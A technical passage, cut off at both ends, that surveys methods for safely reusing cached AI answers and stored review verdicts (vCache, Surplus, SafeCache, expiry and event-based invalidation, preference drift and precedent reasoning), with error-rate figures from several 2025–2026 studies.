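Schroeder and colleagues designed vCache to keep errors within a limit set by the operator. Each stored entry has its own record of past matches. When an entry is the nearest neighbour of a query but vCache still sends the query to the language model, it checks whether the stored answer would have been right. It then adds the similarity and the result of that check to the entry's record.

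From this record it estimates how the chance of a correct match depends on the similarity *s*, by fitting an S-shaped curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*(*s* − *m*)))

The midpoint *m* is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and *g* sets how steeply the curve rises there. One entry may have a midpoint of 0.75 and another 0.98.

A curve fitted to a handful of results could easily overestimate the chance of a correct match, so vCache raises the curve's midpoint to a value that the true midpoint probably does not exceed, for example with 95% confidence. It then takes this chance from the shifted curve and multiplies it by 0.95, in case the shift was too small. It repeats this at many confidence levels and keeps the estimate that permits the most reuse, referred to below as *a*.

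Finally, vCache decides at random whether to reuse the answer. If it does so with probability *r*, the query gets a wrong answer only when the cache reuses the stored answer and that answer is wrong, which has a probability of at most *r*(1 − *a*). To keep this within a budget *b*, the cache sets

*r* = *b* / (1 − *a*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With an estimated correctness of 0.95 and a budget of 1%, *r* is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The cache reuses the stored answer for one query in five and asks the model for the other four. Once the estimate reaches 0.99, it can reuse the answer every time.

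The fresh answers keep the overall error rate in this example at 1%, but each reused answer still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the stored items were approvals of code, one in twenty reused approvals could be wrong while the system stayed within its error limit.

vCache is also slow to start. It needs at least four results for an entry before it can reuse that entry's answer. Cui and colleagues found that 33–64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four, and that it used only 12–55% of the errors its budget allowed. They and Xin and Abouelseoud each reimplemented vCache from its published code. Both found error rates well below the budget, but their hit rates on chatbot prompts at a 1% budget were very different, at 16.4% and 1.2%.

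One possible explanation is that the versions had different rules for adding entries to the cache. The published algorithm creates a new entry only when the stored answer was wrong, so results for a popular question collect under one entry. Cui and colleagues added an entry for every miss, while Xin and Abouelseoud describe adding one for every request. The more entries a cache holds for one question, the longer each takes to collect four results. An operator reusing verdicts could avoid some of this delay by not creating a new entry when a new verdict confirms an old one.

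### Surplus: one budget for all queries

vCache applies its limit to each query separately, which spends the budget inefficiently. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive and the budget is 1%, or 10 errors. For 200 of the queries, the stored answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. For another 100 the chance is 3%, and for the remaining 700 it is 20%. Under vCache's rule, the cache would reuse answers for all of the 200, a third of the 100 and one in twenty of the 700. That gives about 268 hits and 9 expected errors, 7 of which come from the riskiest group. A cache that reused answers for the 300 safer queries and no others would get more hits with only 4 expected errors.

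Surplus, the cache that Cui and colleagues designed, allocates its budget in this way. It puts queries in the same cluster when fresh answers confirm that they can share a stored answer, and it pools the results for each cluster, so a new paraphrase can use the results of earlier queries. If a cluster has too few results for its own curve, Surplus uses an average from clusters with a similar number of correct matches. It uses these curves to give each query a risk score, which is a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the stored answer is wrong.

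Surplus then sorts the scores into 48 bins. For each bin, it counts the queries and estimates from past results how often the stored answer would be wrong. Every 100 queries, it works out how many bins it can open, starting with the lowest risk, before the estimated errors plus a safety margin reach three-quarters of the budget. Queries in open bins get stored answers, except for a random fifth that Surplus sends to the language model as audits. Surplus also sends all queries in closed bins to the model, and it uses their answers to check whether a closed bin has become safe to open. If errors build up faster than the budget allows, Surplus closes bins.

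Cui and colleagues compared the methods on five streams of queries, each with error rate limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 15 tests. A method passed a test only if its error rate stayed within the limit in every run.

| Method | Cells passed, out of 15 | Worst error, as a multiple of the budget | Hit rate on web searches at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 | 23.2%, but over budget |
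| Threshold calibrated once | 12 | 18.0 | 5.4% |
| vCache | 14 | 1.4 | 3.5% |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 | 6.9% |

The calibrated threshold failed three times, all on a stream sorted by category. It was calibrated on the first 10% of the queries, which differed from the later ones. With an error budget of 1%, its final error rate was more than 11%. vCache failed once, on the same stream.

On the three streams in random order, Surplus had 40% more hits than vCache, but vCache had slightly more on the sorted stream at a 1% budget. When the researchers kept Surplus's risk scores but restored vCache's per-query rule, errors reached 2.8 times the budget on the streams that changed over time. The shared budget and its continual correction therefore seem to matter more for safety than the better risk scores.

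The comparison somewhat favours Surplus, because Surplus's designers ran the comparison and chose their method's settings using other queries from three of the five streams. But they used the same settings throughout, including on the two streams that changed over time.

### What each guarantee assumes

A fixed threshold comes with no guarantee. It stays within a budget only if the operator happens to have chosen well.

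Conformal risk control, the method behind the calibrated threshold, limits the error rate. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, sets out the general rule. To apply it to a cache, the operator labels *n* past cases and counts, for each possible threshold, the number *k* for which the cache would have wrongly reused a judgment. The operator then picks the loosest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the allowed error rate. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for an error in the next case. With 999 labelled cases and an allowed error rate of 1%, the chosen threshold may produce at most nine errors. At the same allowed rate, no threshold qualifies with fewer than 99 cases, even if there were no errors.

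This rule keeps the expected error on the next case within the budget if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. It doesn't assume any curve has a particular shape. But sorting the stream breaks exchangeability, and so does a growing cache, because later queries have more entries to match. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the operator might have labelled, so a threshold based on an unlucky sample can lead to an error rate above the budget.

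vCache needs two assumptions. The queries must be independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and the S-shaped curve must correctly describe every entry. Schroeder and colleagues support the second assumption with plots for the two entries with the most results, 42 and 33, and for all entries combined. This is thin evidence about the many entries with only a few results, and a combined curve can look smooth even if the individual ones do not. Their proof also requires pessimistic values for both the midpoint and the steepness of the curve, whereas in their experiments they adjusted only the midpoint.

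Surplus's one formal result is that its random audits give an unbiased estimate of the errors it has made, whatever order the queries arrive in. It has no proof that its total error stays within the budget, so the evidence for that comes from the 15 tests.

Real queries change enough over time to affect how safe reuse is. Xin and Abouelseoud examined three and a half years of messages to Comcast's support account. They counted two messages as equivalent if staff had sent nearly identical replies. Among matches with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.97, 1.0% were equivalent in the earlier messages and 5.2% in the later ones. A checker trained on the earlier matches did worse on the later ones than an untrained checker. This change made reuse safer, but a change in the other direction would have pushed the error rate above the limit for a threshold set on the earlier messages.

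These low shares are also a reason to doubt that a similarity of 0.9 is strong evidence. But they probably understate how often reuse would have been acceptable, since two differently worded replies can both be right.

All of these methods also depend on whoever decides whether a stored answer would have been right. Cui and colleagues note that a budget is only as strict as that feedback, and that human reviewers were stricter than the labels for the web searches. When they replaced one AI judge with a newer one on the chatbot prompts and kept the operator's budget the same, both vCache and Surplus lost between 38% and 56% of their hits, because the new judge accepted fewer reuses.

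### How a small budget can hide many errors

These budgets count errors as a share of all queries, so with a budget *b* and a hit rate *h*, up to *b*/*h* of the hits can be wrong. On web searches with a 1% budget, Surplus had a hit rate of 6.9%, so up to 14.5% of its hits could have been wrong without exceeding the budget.

The actual figures were not much better. The table below converts the results on web searches into the share of hits that were wrong.

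| Budget | vCache: hit rate | vCache: share of hits that were wrong | Surplus: hit rate | Surplus: share of hits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.7% |

Cutting vCache's budget to a quarter left its hits almost as unreliable as before. This is because, under the formula for *r*, halving the budget halves the chance of reusing a doubtful answer but doesn't change the chance that the answer is wrong, so the operator gets fewer hits of about the same quality. Surplus, by contrast, improves as the budget shrinks because it closes its riskiest bins first.

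On chatbot prompts with a 1% error budget, fewer than 1% of vCache's hits and about 2% of Surplus's were wrong. Web searches are harder. Schroeder and colleagues suggest an error budget of 0.5% for safety-critical uses, but at that setting one in nine of vCache's hits on web searches was wrong.

If the hit rate is no higher than the error budget, every hit can be wrong without exceeding the budget. Exact matching found an earlier decision for 0.9% of pull requests, so a 1% budget would not limit errors among those reused decisions.

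For oversight, the operator should directly limit the share of reused verdicts that are wrong, because the break-even calculation uses that error rate. At a hit rate of 6.9%, a 1% limit allows wrong reused verdicts in 0.069% of all cases. If 9.6% of reused verdicts were wrong, as with Surplus's answers to web searches, saving a $2 review would be worthwhile only if a wrong verdict cost less than about $21 on average.

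### From answers to verdicts

Each miss in an answer cache provides evidence about when stored answers can be reused. The language model has to generate a new answer anyway, and comparing it with the stored one shows whether the stored one would have been good enough. A verdict cache can gather the same evidence by comparing each new verdict with the nearest stored one. Verdicts are easier to compare, since two verdicts of "approve" agree, while two long answers may need a judge to compare them. But if people give the verdicts, each comparison requires a human review.

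In the earlier vCache example, where the estimated correctness was 0.95, a hundred matching outputs would need 80 reviews. At $2 per review, the cache would save $40 out of $200 and produce one false verdict on average. A stored verdict with four or fewer later matches would save nothing, because vCache would send all of them for review.

Inconsistent reviewers limit reuse further. If a second review contradicts the first in 5% of cases, even for identical outputs, the true chance that a stored verdict matches a fresh one is at most 95%. With a 1% limit on the error rate, vCache should then reuse a verdict at most one time in five, however close the match.

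The most serious difficulty is that bad outputs may be rare. If only 0.5% of an agent's changes deserve rejection, a system that approved every change unread would be wrong 0.5% of the time and would meet a 1% error budget. vCache could learn to do almost the same thing. A stored approval would match nearly every fresh verdict, even on changes unrelated to the approved one, so the fitted curve would be high at every similarity. An overall error budget is therefore the wrong safeguard for approvals. The operator needs a separate limit on the share of bad outputs that the system approves, and has to find enough bad outputs to measure that share.

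Content moderation offers more direct evidence, because the stored items are human verdicts. Lu and colleagues had 20 moderators sort 50,000 posts into four levels of risk, and used 40,000 of them as the stored cases for the CaseLaw system. Each case has its own similarity threshold, which the researchers set using other labelled posts, weighing the violations it caught against the safe posts it wrongly flagged. To label a new post, the system finds the 16 nearest cases and takes a vote among those whose thresholds the post meets. If it meets none, the post goes to a person.

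CaseLaw did better than the fine-tuned models it was tested against, but about 15% of the posts it labelled safe were ones that moderators had put in a risk category. Inconsistent labels probably explain only part of this, because in each round of labelling, moderators rechecked a random tenth of the labels without seeing the originals and had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. The 15% rate is far above 1%, though it might be lower for other kinds of content, since these posts concerned hostility between men and women, which is often expressed through sarcasm and insinuation.

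TikTok uses similarity more narrowly, to catch new videos that resemble known violations. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how moderators or software choose "seed" videos from a harmful trend. The system can restrict a new video, flag it for review or refer it to moderators for further action, depending on how close it is to a seed. In a check of three trends, the system found more than 95% of the offending videos, while the existing classifier found fewer than 3%.

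This design avoids two of the problems above. It reuses only rejections, so a loose match may restrict an innocent video but cannot approve a harmful one. It also judges each seed by its precision, the share of retrieved videos that were violations, so its errors are visible even when its hit rate is low. When the system selects seeds from past data, it keeps those whose precision was high enough over a recent period. Liang and colleagues state that this assumes future precision will be about the same as past precision. They also monitor the results and adjust the seeds and thresholds as a trend develops, which is necessary because the assumption can fail at any time.

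## When the circumstances, the rules or the time have changed

An identical output can need a new verdict when the circumstances, the rules or the time have changed, as in the earlier example of a longer time limit on network requests. Comparing outputs can't reveal such changes, so a system that reuses verdicts has to track them separately.

### Matching the conditions behind a stored result

*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCache, a cache of AI answers that uses similarity only to find a stored answer it might reuse. SafeCache then checks whether the conditions that made that answer safe still hold.

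The software lists the conditions that the stored answer depends on and, separately, the corresponding facts in the new request. These include whether the user has permission, whose record the request concerns, whether a booking has gone through, and whether the right response is an answer or a refusal. For each stored condition, the software finds the fact that supports it best and gives the pair a score *m* between 0 and 1. The overall mismatch is the average of 1 − *m* over all the conditions.

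Averaging match scores across conditions can hide a decisive difference. If nine conditions match perfectly and a tenth scores 0.2, the average mismatch is only 0.08, even if the tenth condition is that the user is allowed to see the record. SafeCache therefore uses separate rules to detect explicit contradictions, such as permission in the old case and a denial in the new one. A contradiction blocks direct reuse, however well the other conditions match.

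SafeCache treats a candidate as doubtful if its mismatch is moderate, or if its conditions fit two facts almost equally well, since the software may then have compared the conditions with the wrong facts. It sends doubtful candidates to a verifier, a language model that reads both requests, their contexts and the stored answer. SafeCache reuses the answer only if the verifier replies "valid". Otherwise, or if the system has no verifier calls left, SafeCache generates a new answer.

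A candidate with a contradiction can also go to the verifier if the two requests are similar enough. This helped in testing, where about a third of the contradiction warnings were false alarms. The verifier accepted just over half of the wrongly flagged answers and only nine invalid ones.

Pan and colleagues tested the system on 3,225 pairs of a stored answer and a new request. The stored answer was still valid in 52% of the pairs, so no system could safely reuse more than that.

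| Method | Safe reuse, as a share of all requests | Share of reused answers that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, most cautious setting | 36.4% | 0.18% |
| SafeCache, least cautious setting | 40.9% | 0.42% |
| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.80 | 41.9% | 15.8% |
| Fixed similarity threshold of 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% |

SafeCache is far safer than a loose threshold, but a strict threshold comes close to it. The same threshold let through far more errors in Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, so these pairs were probably easier to separate than ordinary queries. Pan and colleagues label the 0.99 result "vCache", but they used a fixed threshold, not the correctness curves that vCache fits to each entry.

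The verifier accounts for much of the benefit. When the researchers replaced it with fresh answers for every doubtful case, unsafe reuse fell to zero, but safe reuse dropped by 13 percentage points. When they reused all the doubtful answers without checking them, safe reuse rose by only 0.3 points and the unsafe share rose by 0.8 points. Removing the contradiction rules made both measures worse. Safe reuse fell from 40.2% to 31.9%, probably because the system then needed stricter limits elsewhere to avoid unsafe reuse on the tuning data.

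These measured error rates are not guaranteed. At its most cautious setting, SafeCache was meant to allow no unsafe reuse, but it allowed some in 9 of 20 test runs. The rules for extracting conditions are also fixed in advance, and the test cases involved the kinds of change that the rules cover. For example, an approval of a longer time limit may depend on whether another company's server will wait that long, but SafeCache would not check this unless somebody had written a rule for it.

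Because the verifier reads the whole new case, its check is almost a fresh AI review. The method therefore makes most sense when the old verdict came from an expensive human review, since a cheaper AI check can show that the verdict no longer applies.

### Checking whether the evidence still supports the result

Another way to detect changed circumstances is to gather the evidence again. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on systems that search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which bases its answer on them. When a new question resembles an old one, the cache repeats the search but reuses the old answer only if it passes four tests, or gates:

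- The two questions are similar enough.
- The new search finds largely the same passages as the old one.
- Any passage found by both searches is still the same version.
- At least 60% of the significant words in the stored answer appear in the passages that the new search found.

Shah ran 12,000 queries with a small open model. Half were questions that need facts from several documents, and half were turns in longer conversations. In tests that altered the numbers in the documents after the cache had stored its answers, an ordinary similarity cache gave a wrong stored answer to 35% of the multi-document questions and 51.5% of the conversational ones. The four gates cut these figures to 0% and 1.5%.

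Removing the gate that compares words raised the share of queries that received a wrong stored answer by about 12 percentage points on both sets of questions, averaged over all the kinds of test. Removing the gate for overlapping passages or the one for versions changed that share by at most 0.1 points. Those two gates may still be useful, because when two gates catch the same bad answer, removing only one of them doesn't let that answer through.

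The cache became safer mainly by reusing much less. With altered documents, the share of queries it answered from storage fell from 62% to 0.5% for the multi-document questions and from 56.5% to 2% for the conversations. In those conversations, about three-quarters of the few stored answers it still gave were wrong. Overall, the system was only 4–7% faster than one with no cache.

Shah attributes much of the lost reuse on the multi-document questions to a fault in the version gate, which reacted to small differences in the wording of answers. The timings suggest that the word comparison was the cause instead. Removing it cut the typical response time from 1.05 to 0.74 seconds, while removing the version gate made the system no faster.

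The safety measure also makes the gates look better than they are, because it counts a wrong answer only if it came from the cache. When the multi-document questions were exact repeats and no document had changed, the ordinary cache still gave wrong answers to 15.5% of queries, presumably because the model had answered those questions wrongly the first time. A fresh answer might have been just as wrong, so reusing the old one may have done no extra harm.

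Software could check a reviewer's recorded reasons against the latest evidence, which it could not do with a bare verdict such as "approve". If Alice approved a change because the tests covered failed payments, software could check that the latest test report still lists those tests. Comparing words would not be enough, because a report that the tests for failed payments "did not run" uses almost all the same words as her reason.

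### The gap between check and use

Even a verdict the reviewer has just given can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Security engineers speak of a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks that an action is allowed, the situation changes, and the program still acts on the old check.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how outdated approval decisions are when they take effect in self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings. A controller proposes an adjustment and a language model approves or rejects it, but the system keeps changing while the model works. If the system runs one step every quarter of a second and approval takes two seconds, the decision is based on the system's state eight steps earlier.

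The researchers replayed recordings from five simulated systems. For each proposed action, they used a simple rule to decide whether it was acceptable at the time of the check and whether the same action was acceptable at a later step. In a sensor network, for instance, an action was acceptable if packet loss, the share of messages that never arrive, was no higher than 0.10. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in a system that assigns computing jobs and 48.4% in the sensor network.

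The effect of waiting longer varied by system. In the sensor network and a cloud-computing tool, close to 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and further delay made little difference. If half of all moments were acceptable, verdicts at two unrelated moments would differ 50% of the time, so a verdict in these systems may be almost useless for predicting the verdict one step later. In an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. These figures include both approvals that became unsafe and rejections that became unnecessary. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator.

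To estimate how long an approval will remain valid, Shraga and colleagues divide the distance from the limit by the recent rate of change:

lifetime = (limit − current reading) / recent change per step

If the limit on packet loss is 0.10, the current reading is 0.06 and the reading has recently changed by 0.01 per step, the lifetime is 0.04/0.01, or four steps. The system carries out the action if it can do so within four steps. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as leaving the settings alone.

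Without this rule, 3.4–24.7% of approvals that were right when checked were no longer right eight steps later, compared with 0–1.8% with the rule.

The rule is a guarantee only if the reading can never change by more than the assumed amount in one step. The recent rate of change is only an average, and a burst of interference could push packet loss from 0.06 to 0.11 in a single step while the approval still had three steps to run. The average also changes slowly because the latest change has a weight of only 0.1. A jump of 0.05 raises an average of 0.01 to only 0.014.

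A system can also keep its rate of expired approvals low by refusing to act on most approvals, so the losses from caution matter too. Shraga and colleagues examined these losses only in the sensor network, where the lifetime rule performed as well as acting on every approval and a fixed deadline performed worse. But every approval in that test was eight steps old, so any fixed deadline would have accepted all of them or none. The result is therefore weak evidence against deadlines in live use, where some approvals take effect much sooner than others.

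In the main test, the same simple rule gave and scored the approvals, so the results leave out the errors a language model would make. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models gave the approvals, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of these were invalid eight steps later, though some of the invalid ones would have been wrong from the start. The researchers have not yet tested the lifetime rule on approvals from a language model.

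The formula also needs a number with a known limit. An engineer who releases new software to a few users at a time can use the share of requests that fail, but most code reviews produce no such number.

### Expiry dates and events

Without such a number, an operator can give each stored verdict an expiry date or void it when something relevant happens. Expiry dates are simple because the software needs only a clock. But with a 30-day limit, an approval that becomes wrong on day 2 stays in use for another four weeks, and one that is still good on day 31 goes back to a reviewer unnecessarily.

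Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose voiding approvals in response to events. In their example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims is allowed to approve payments below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200.

Their system lists the facts, rules and authority that each approval relied on, and logs everything that happens in the case. The amount is on the list, so the new estimate voids the approval and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. The system checks again just before paying. If another estimate brought the amount back to $4,800, the old approval would remain void and the claim would need a new decision.

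A simpler system could void the approval whenever anything about the case changed. Bhadane and colleagues compared this approach with one that tracks only the relevant facts. In five scripted cases where 10–20 irrelevant events followed an approval, tracking the whole state led to 74 repeat decisions, while tracking only the relevant facts led to none. In a separate set of 42 scripted cases, both approaches caught all 15 approvals that had become invalid, but tracking the whole state took 23 repeat decisions, compared with 19 for the selective approach.

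The researchers wrote these cases themselves and told the system which facts were relevant, so the comparison shows how much selective tracking can save when the list of relevant facts is correct. Leaving out a fact that matters is riskier than including one that doesn't, as with the key of an exact-match cache. For actions that are hard to undo, tracking every fact therefore seems the better starting point until the operator has evidence about which facts reviewers ignore.

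A correct list can still cause unnecessary reviews. In one scripted case, the system required a new decision because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same approval limit. Recording that the approval relied on an amount "below $5,000" would have avoided this, as long as the reviewer had not used the exact figure for anything else.

Rechecking also creates more work for people. In the 42 cases, the selective system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for a system that never rechecked approvals. The latter is a weak baseline, because software that reapplied the payment limit before paying would also have caught the $7,200 claim.

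Voiding a past judgment when a relevant event occurs fails if the event never reaches the log. An inspector may send a report late, or someone may edit a database directly. An expiry date limits how long a missed event can do harm, so it makes sense to use both methods.

Circumstances can change between the last check and the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent system that requires approval before it changes a protected file. One session reads the file and asks for permission to rewrite it. While it waits, a second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. The first session then receives its approval, which nobody has revoked, but using it would overwrite the newer version.

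Checking the file's version just before writing reduces the risk, but another session could still save a change between the check and the write. To prevent this, the check and the write have to happen as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends a similar check immediately before a merge or a software release. The check covers the output, the rules, the reviewer's authority, the scope of the approval and whether the agent has already used that approval.

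Even this leaves a gap when another organisation completes the action. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' cases, the facts changed after the system had sent a valid instruction but before the outside provider carried it out, so the system could only compensate for the result.

### Which verdicts to void after a rule change

A rule change can reverse a verdict even when the facts stay the same. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an account under investigation for abusing a referral scheme. The finding "no violation" scored four points and "misleading ad copy", which calls for closing the account, scored three. The original rule was to follow the highest score, so the account stayed open. An amended rule gave priority to the finding that called for closure, so the same scores now required closing the account.

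An exact-match cache whose key includes the rules version voids every stored verdict after any amendment, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. If the cache holds 10,000 verdicts and a review costs $2, replacing them all costs $20,000. An operator can avoid much of this cost by working out which verdicts the amendment could have changed and replacing only those.

When the rules change, the operator often needs to recheck only some of the stored judgments. If the new rules keep every old prohibition and add more, the stored rejections remain valid and only the approvals need rechecking. If the new rules only allow more, the operator can keep the approvals and recheck the rejections.

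The next step is to find the verdicts that the amendment concerns. When a rule changes in the CaseLaw moderation system, Lu and colleagues have moderators look for stored cases within the rule's scope, partly by searching for keywords about the people or subjects involved. The moderators read these cases and correct the labels and recorded reasons where necessary. They can keep the embeddings, which saves work, because an embedding represents the post and does not depend on the verdict. However, a keyword search can miss posts that refer to a subject indirectly, and many posts in this system rely on insinuation.

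Amending one rule can also affect verdicts under other rules whose wording hasn't changed. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation by AI models, maps how one rule can determine whether another applies, override it or change its threshold. For example, if a platform narrows its exception for satire, it also has to reconsider jokes that it approved under its rules on insults and threats.

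A change can affect only a small share of results. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 312 research records from which a program had extracted a numerical limit. A newer version of the program, which interpreted the records differently, changed 11 of the 312 results (3.5%). Six had a different number, four had gained or lost a number, and one had the same number from a different source. If each record had needed a human review, voiding all the results would have caused 301 unnecessary reviews. But the results were mostly numbers, not verdicts, and a single archive can't establish a typical rate.

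Software also has to detect changes to the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this with Make, a common tool for building programs, which repeats a step when any of its listed inputs has a newer date than the result. In four scenarios with an ordinary edit to the rules, Make always detected the change when the rules file was a listed input, and never otherwise. But when the edited file kept its old date, Make got the right outcome in only one of four scenarios, even with the file listed. Comparing file contents worked in all 24 scenarios they tried. A verdict cache should therefore identify the rules by a hash of their text, because copying or restoring a file can leave it with a misleading date.

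In several of these scenarios, the stored result was still correct but its approval was out of date. Reusing the result is still valid, but an organisation that has to prove it follows its current rules may need a new approval, because the old one shows only that the output met the previous rules.

Checking which verdicts need review is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the reviews it avoids. In the workflow that Liu and colleagues studied, successful AI reviews took a median of 737 seconds, or about 12 minutes. A one-minute check that avoided a review would have saved time for all 36 successful reviews on record, but a 15-minute check would have done so for only four.

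### When people's standards drift

People's standards can also change even when the rules don't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and choose the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study used votes on fixed versions of models so that changes in the models would not affect the results.

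Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Votes from the same internet address also became harsher over time, so new visitors with higher standards can't be the whole explanation.

When visitors did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Stored comparisons may therefore stay valid longer than judgments about whether an output is acceptable. An operator who needs to keep human judgments for a long time has a reason to collect comparisons, although a comparison can't show whether a single output should be approved.

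The votes don't directly measure how people would judge an old answer again, because visitors wrote their own prompts and usually voted on new answers. Harder prompts could explain part of the change, but adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month.

Rising standards make stored approvals less reliable but leave most rejections valid. An operator can measure the drift by asking people to judge the same set of old outputs every few months. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, estimating the monthly change from votes that did not involve a particular model and subtracting it from the votes that did. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The method corrects an overall rate and can't identify which approvals people would now withdraw, but a large drift would be a good reason to bring forward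 the expiry dates of all stored approvals.

Some changes of mind are noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person did at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and some cases came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

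The right response depends on why people changed their answers. If they changed their minds after thinking about the question, the later answers deserve more weight. If they were tired or distracted, the later answers are no better than the earlier ones, and combining both gives a more reliable result. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone rarely reveal which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. An operator who stores a short reason with each verdict could at least compare reasons when a later reviewer disagrees.

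Developers who train models on past preferences can also give older judgments less weight, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) did in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They divide the period over which people gave their judgments into steps. A judgment from step *t* has a weight of

γ^(*T* − *t* − 1),

where *T* is the current step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the most recent judgments have a weight of 1, those ten steps older have a weight of 0.60, and those 50 steps older have a weight of 0.08.

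Son and colleagues tested this by changing the preferences partway through their training data. Their method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. The advantage was largest when the change was recent, because most of the data then reflected the old preferences. When preferences did not change, the two methods did equally well.

The simulated changes were often extreme. In one set of tests, the method had no clear advantage unless more than 70% of the preferences had reversed, which is far more drift than the Chatbot Arena votes suggest. In another set, the researchers used the date of the change to choose γ, and an operator would rarely know that date.

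Age is also a crude guide to whether a judgment still holds. The formula reduces the weight of old judgments about protecting medical records and old judgments about a chatbot's tone equally. If an operator knows that only preferences about tone have changed, they would do better to discard the old judgments about tone and keep the rest at full weight.

Old preferences can become misleading as AI systems improve, even if people's standards stay the same. *StalePO* (2026) describes how translation services keep the corrections that human editors made to the output of earlier systems. Because the editors revised those drafts instead of translating from scratch, the corrected versions are often worse than a current system's translations in most respects, and better only where the current system is still weak. The judgment that each correction improved on its draft still holds, but a new system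 that learns to imitate the corrections could translate worse than before.

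## Using past judgments as precedents

When past judgments are used as precedents, the judge rather than the software decides whether an old verdict still applies. Computer scientists and legal theorists have both developed methods for deciding this.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The software retrieves the stored case most like the new one, reuses its solution, revises that solution after testing it, and retains whatever is likely to help next time. In one example, a patient reminds a doctor of someone he treated two weeks earlier. The earlier diagnosis is a useful guide if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only a hair colour.

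For code review, the software would retrieve similar pull requests, propose a verdict based on them, let a reviewer confirm or correct it, and store the result. An automatic cache skips the reviewer's step. This affects learning as well as safety, because case-based programs also store their failures and the reasons for them. If reused approvals are never checked, the wrong ones go undetected and can't be stored as failures.

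Storing every case soon fills a library of verdicts with near-copies. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) describes a method that adds a case only if it is "surprising", meaning that the stored cases did not already predict its outcome. This would keep the library small enough for human judges to use. The operator should still count the unsurprising cases to track how often the library's predictions were right.

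Some early programs compared the surface features of cases, while others used general knowledge of the subject to explain why two cases matched. PROTOS, a program from the 1980s, also kept links between cases that differed in only one or a few features. Such links would be valuable for verdicts. If the library linked the approved clean-up script, which deletes old backups, to a rejected one that deletes recent backups, a reviewer who retrieved either script would see both and the one character that differs between them.

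### Testing whether similar cases get similar verdicts

Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. An operator can test this by removing each stored case in turn, predicting its verdict from its nearest neighbour, and counting how often the prediction is right.

When most verdicts are the same, neighbours often agree by chance, so the overall score can be misleading and the rejected cases are more informative. If 5% of the stored verdicts are rejections, only about 5% of rejected cases would have another rejected case as their nearest neighbour by chance. If 60% did, the library would be grouping bad outputs together, though the other 40% would still have an approved case as their nearest neighbour.

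Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, ran a related test on Reddit moderation decisions and on ratings of the toxicity of social media posts. They measured how often the most common verdict among the *k* nearest past cases was right, and how often at least one of those cases had the right verdict. When *k* was small, some new cases had no right verdict among their nearest cases, so even a perfect choice of precedent would have failed.

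With larger values of *k*, at least one neighbour had the right verdict more often, but this is weak evidence that similarity predicts the verdict. If two verdicts are equally common, 15 cases picked at random will miss the right one only about once in 33,000 tries. The most useful result is for *k* = 1, where both measures give the share of cases whose nearest neighbour has the right verdict.

### When a past decision binds a new one

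Legal theorists use a stricter standard than resemblance, called *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason") reasoning. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains it, a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if no difference between them weakens the case for that outcome. The philosopher John Horty developed this idea into the "result model" of precedent.

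The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the formal definition. Applied to code review, let A(*X*) be the factors in favour of approving a change *X*, and R(*X*) the factors in favour of rejecting it. An approval of *X* requires the approval of a new change *Y* if

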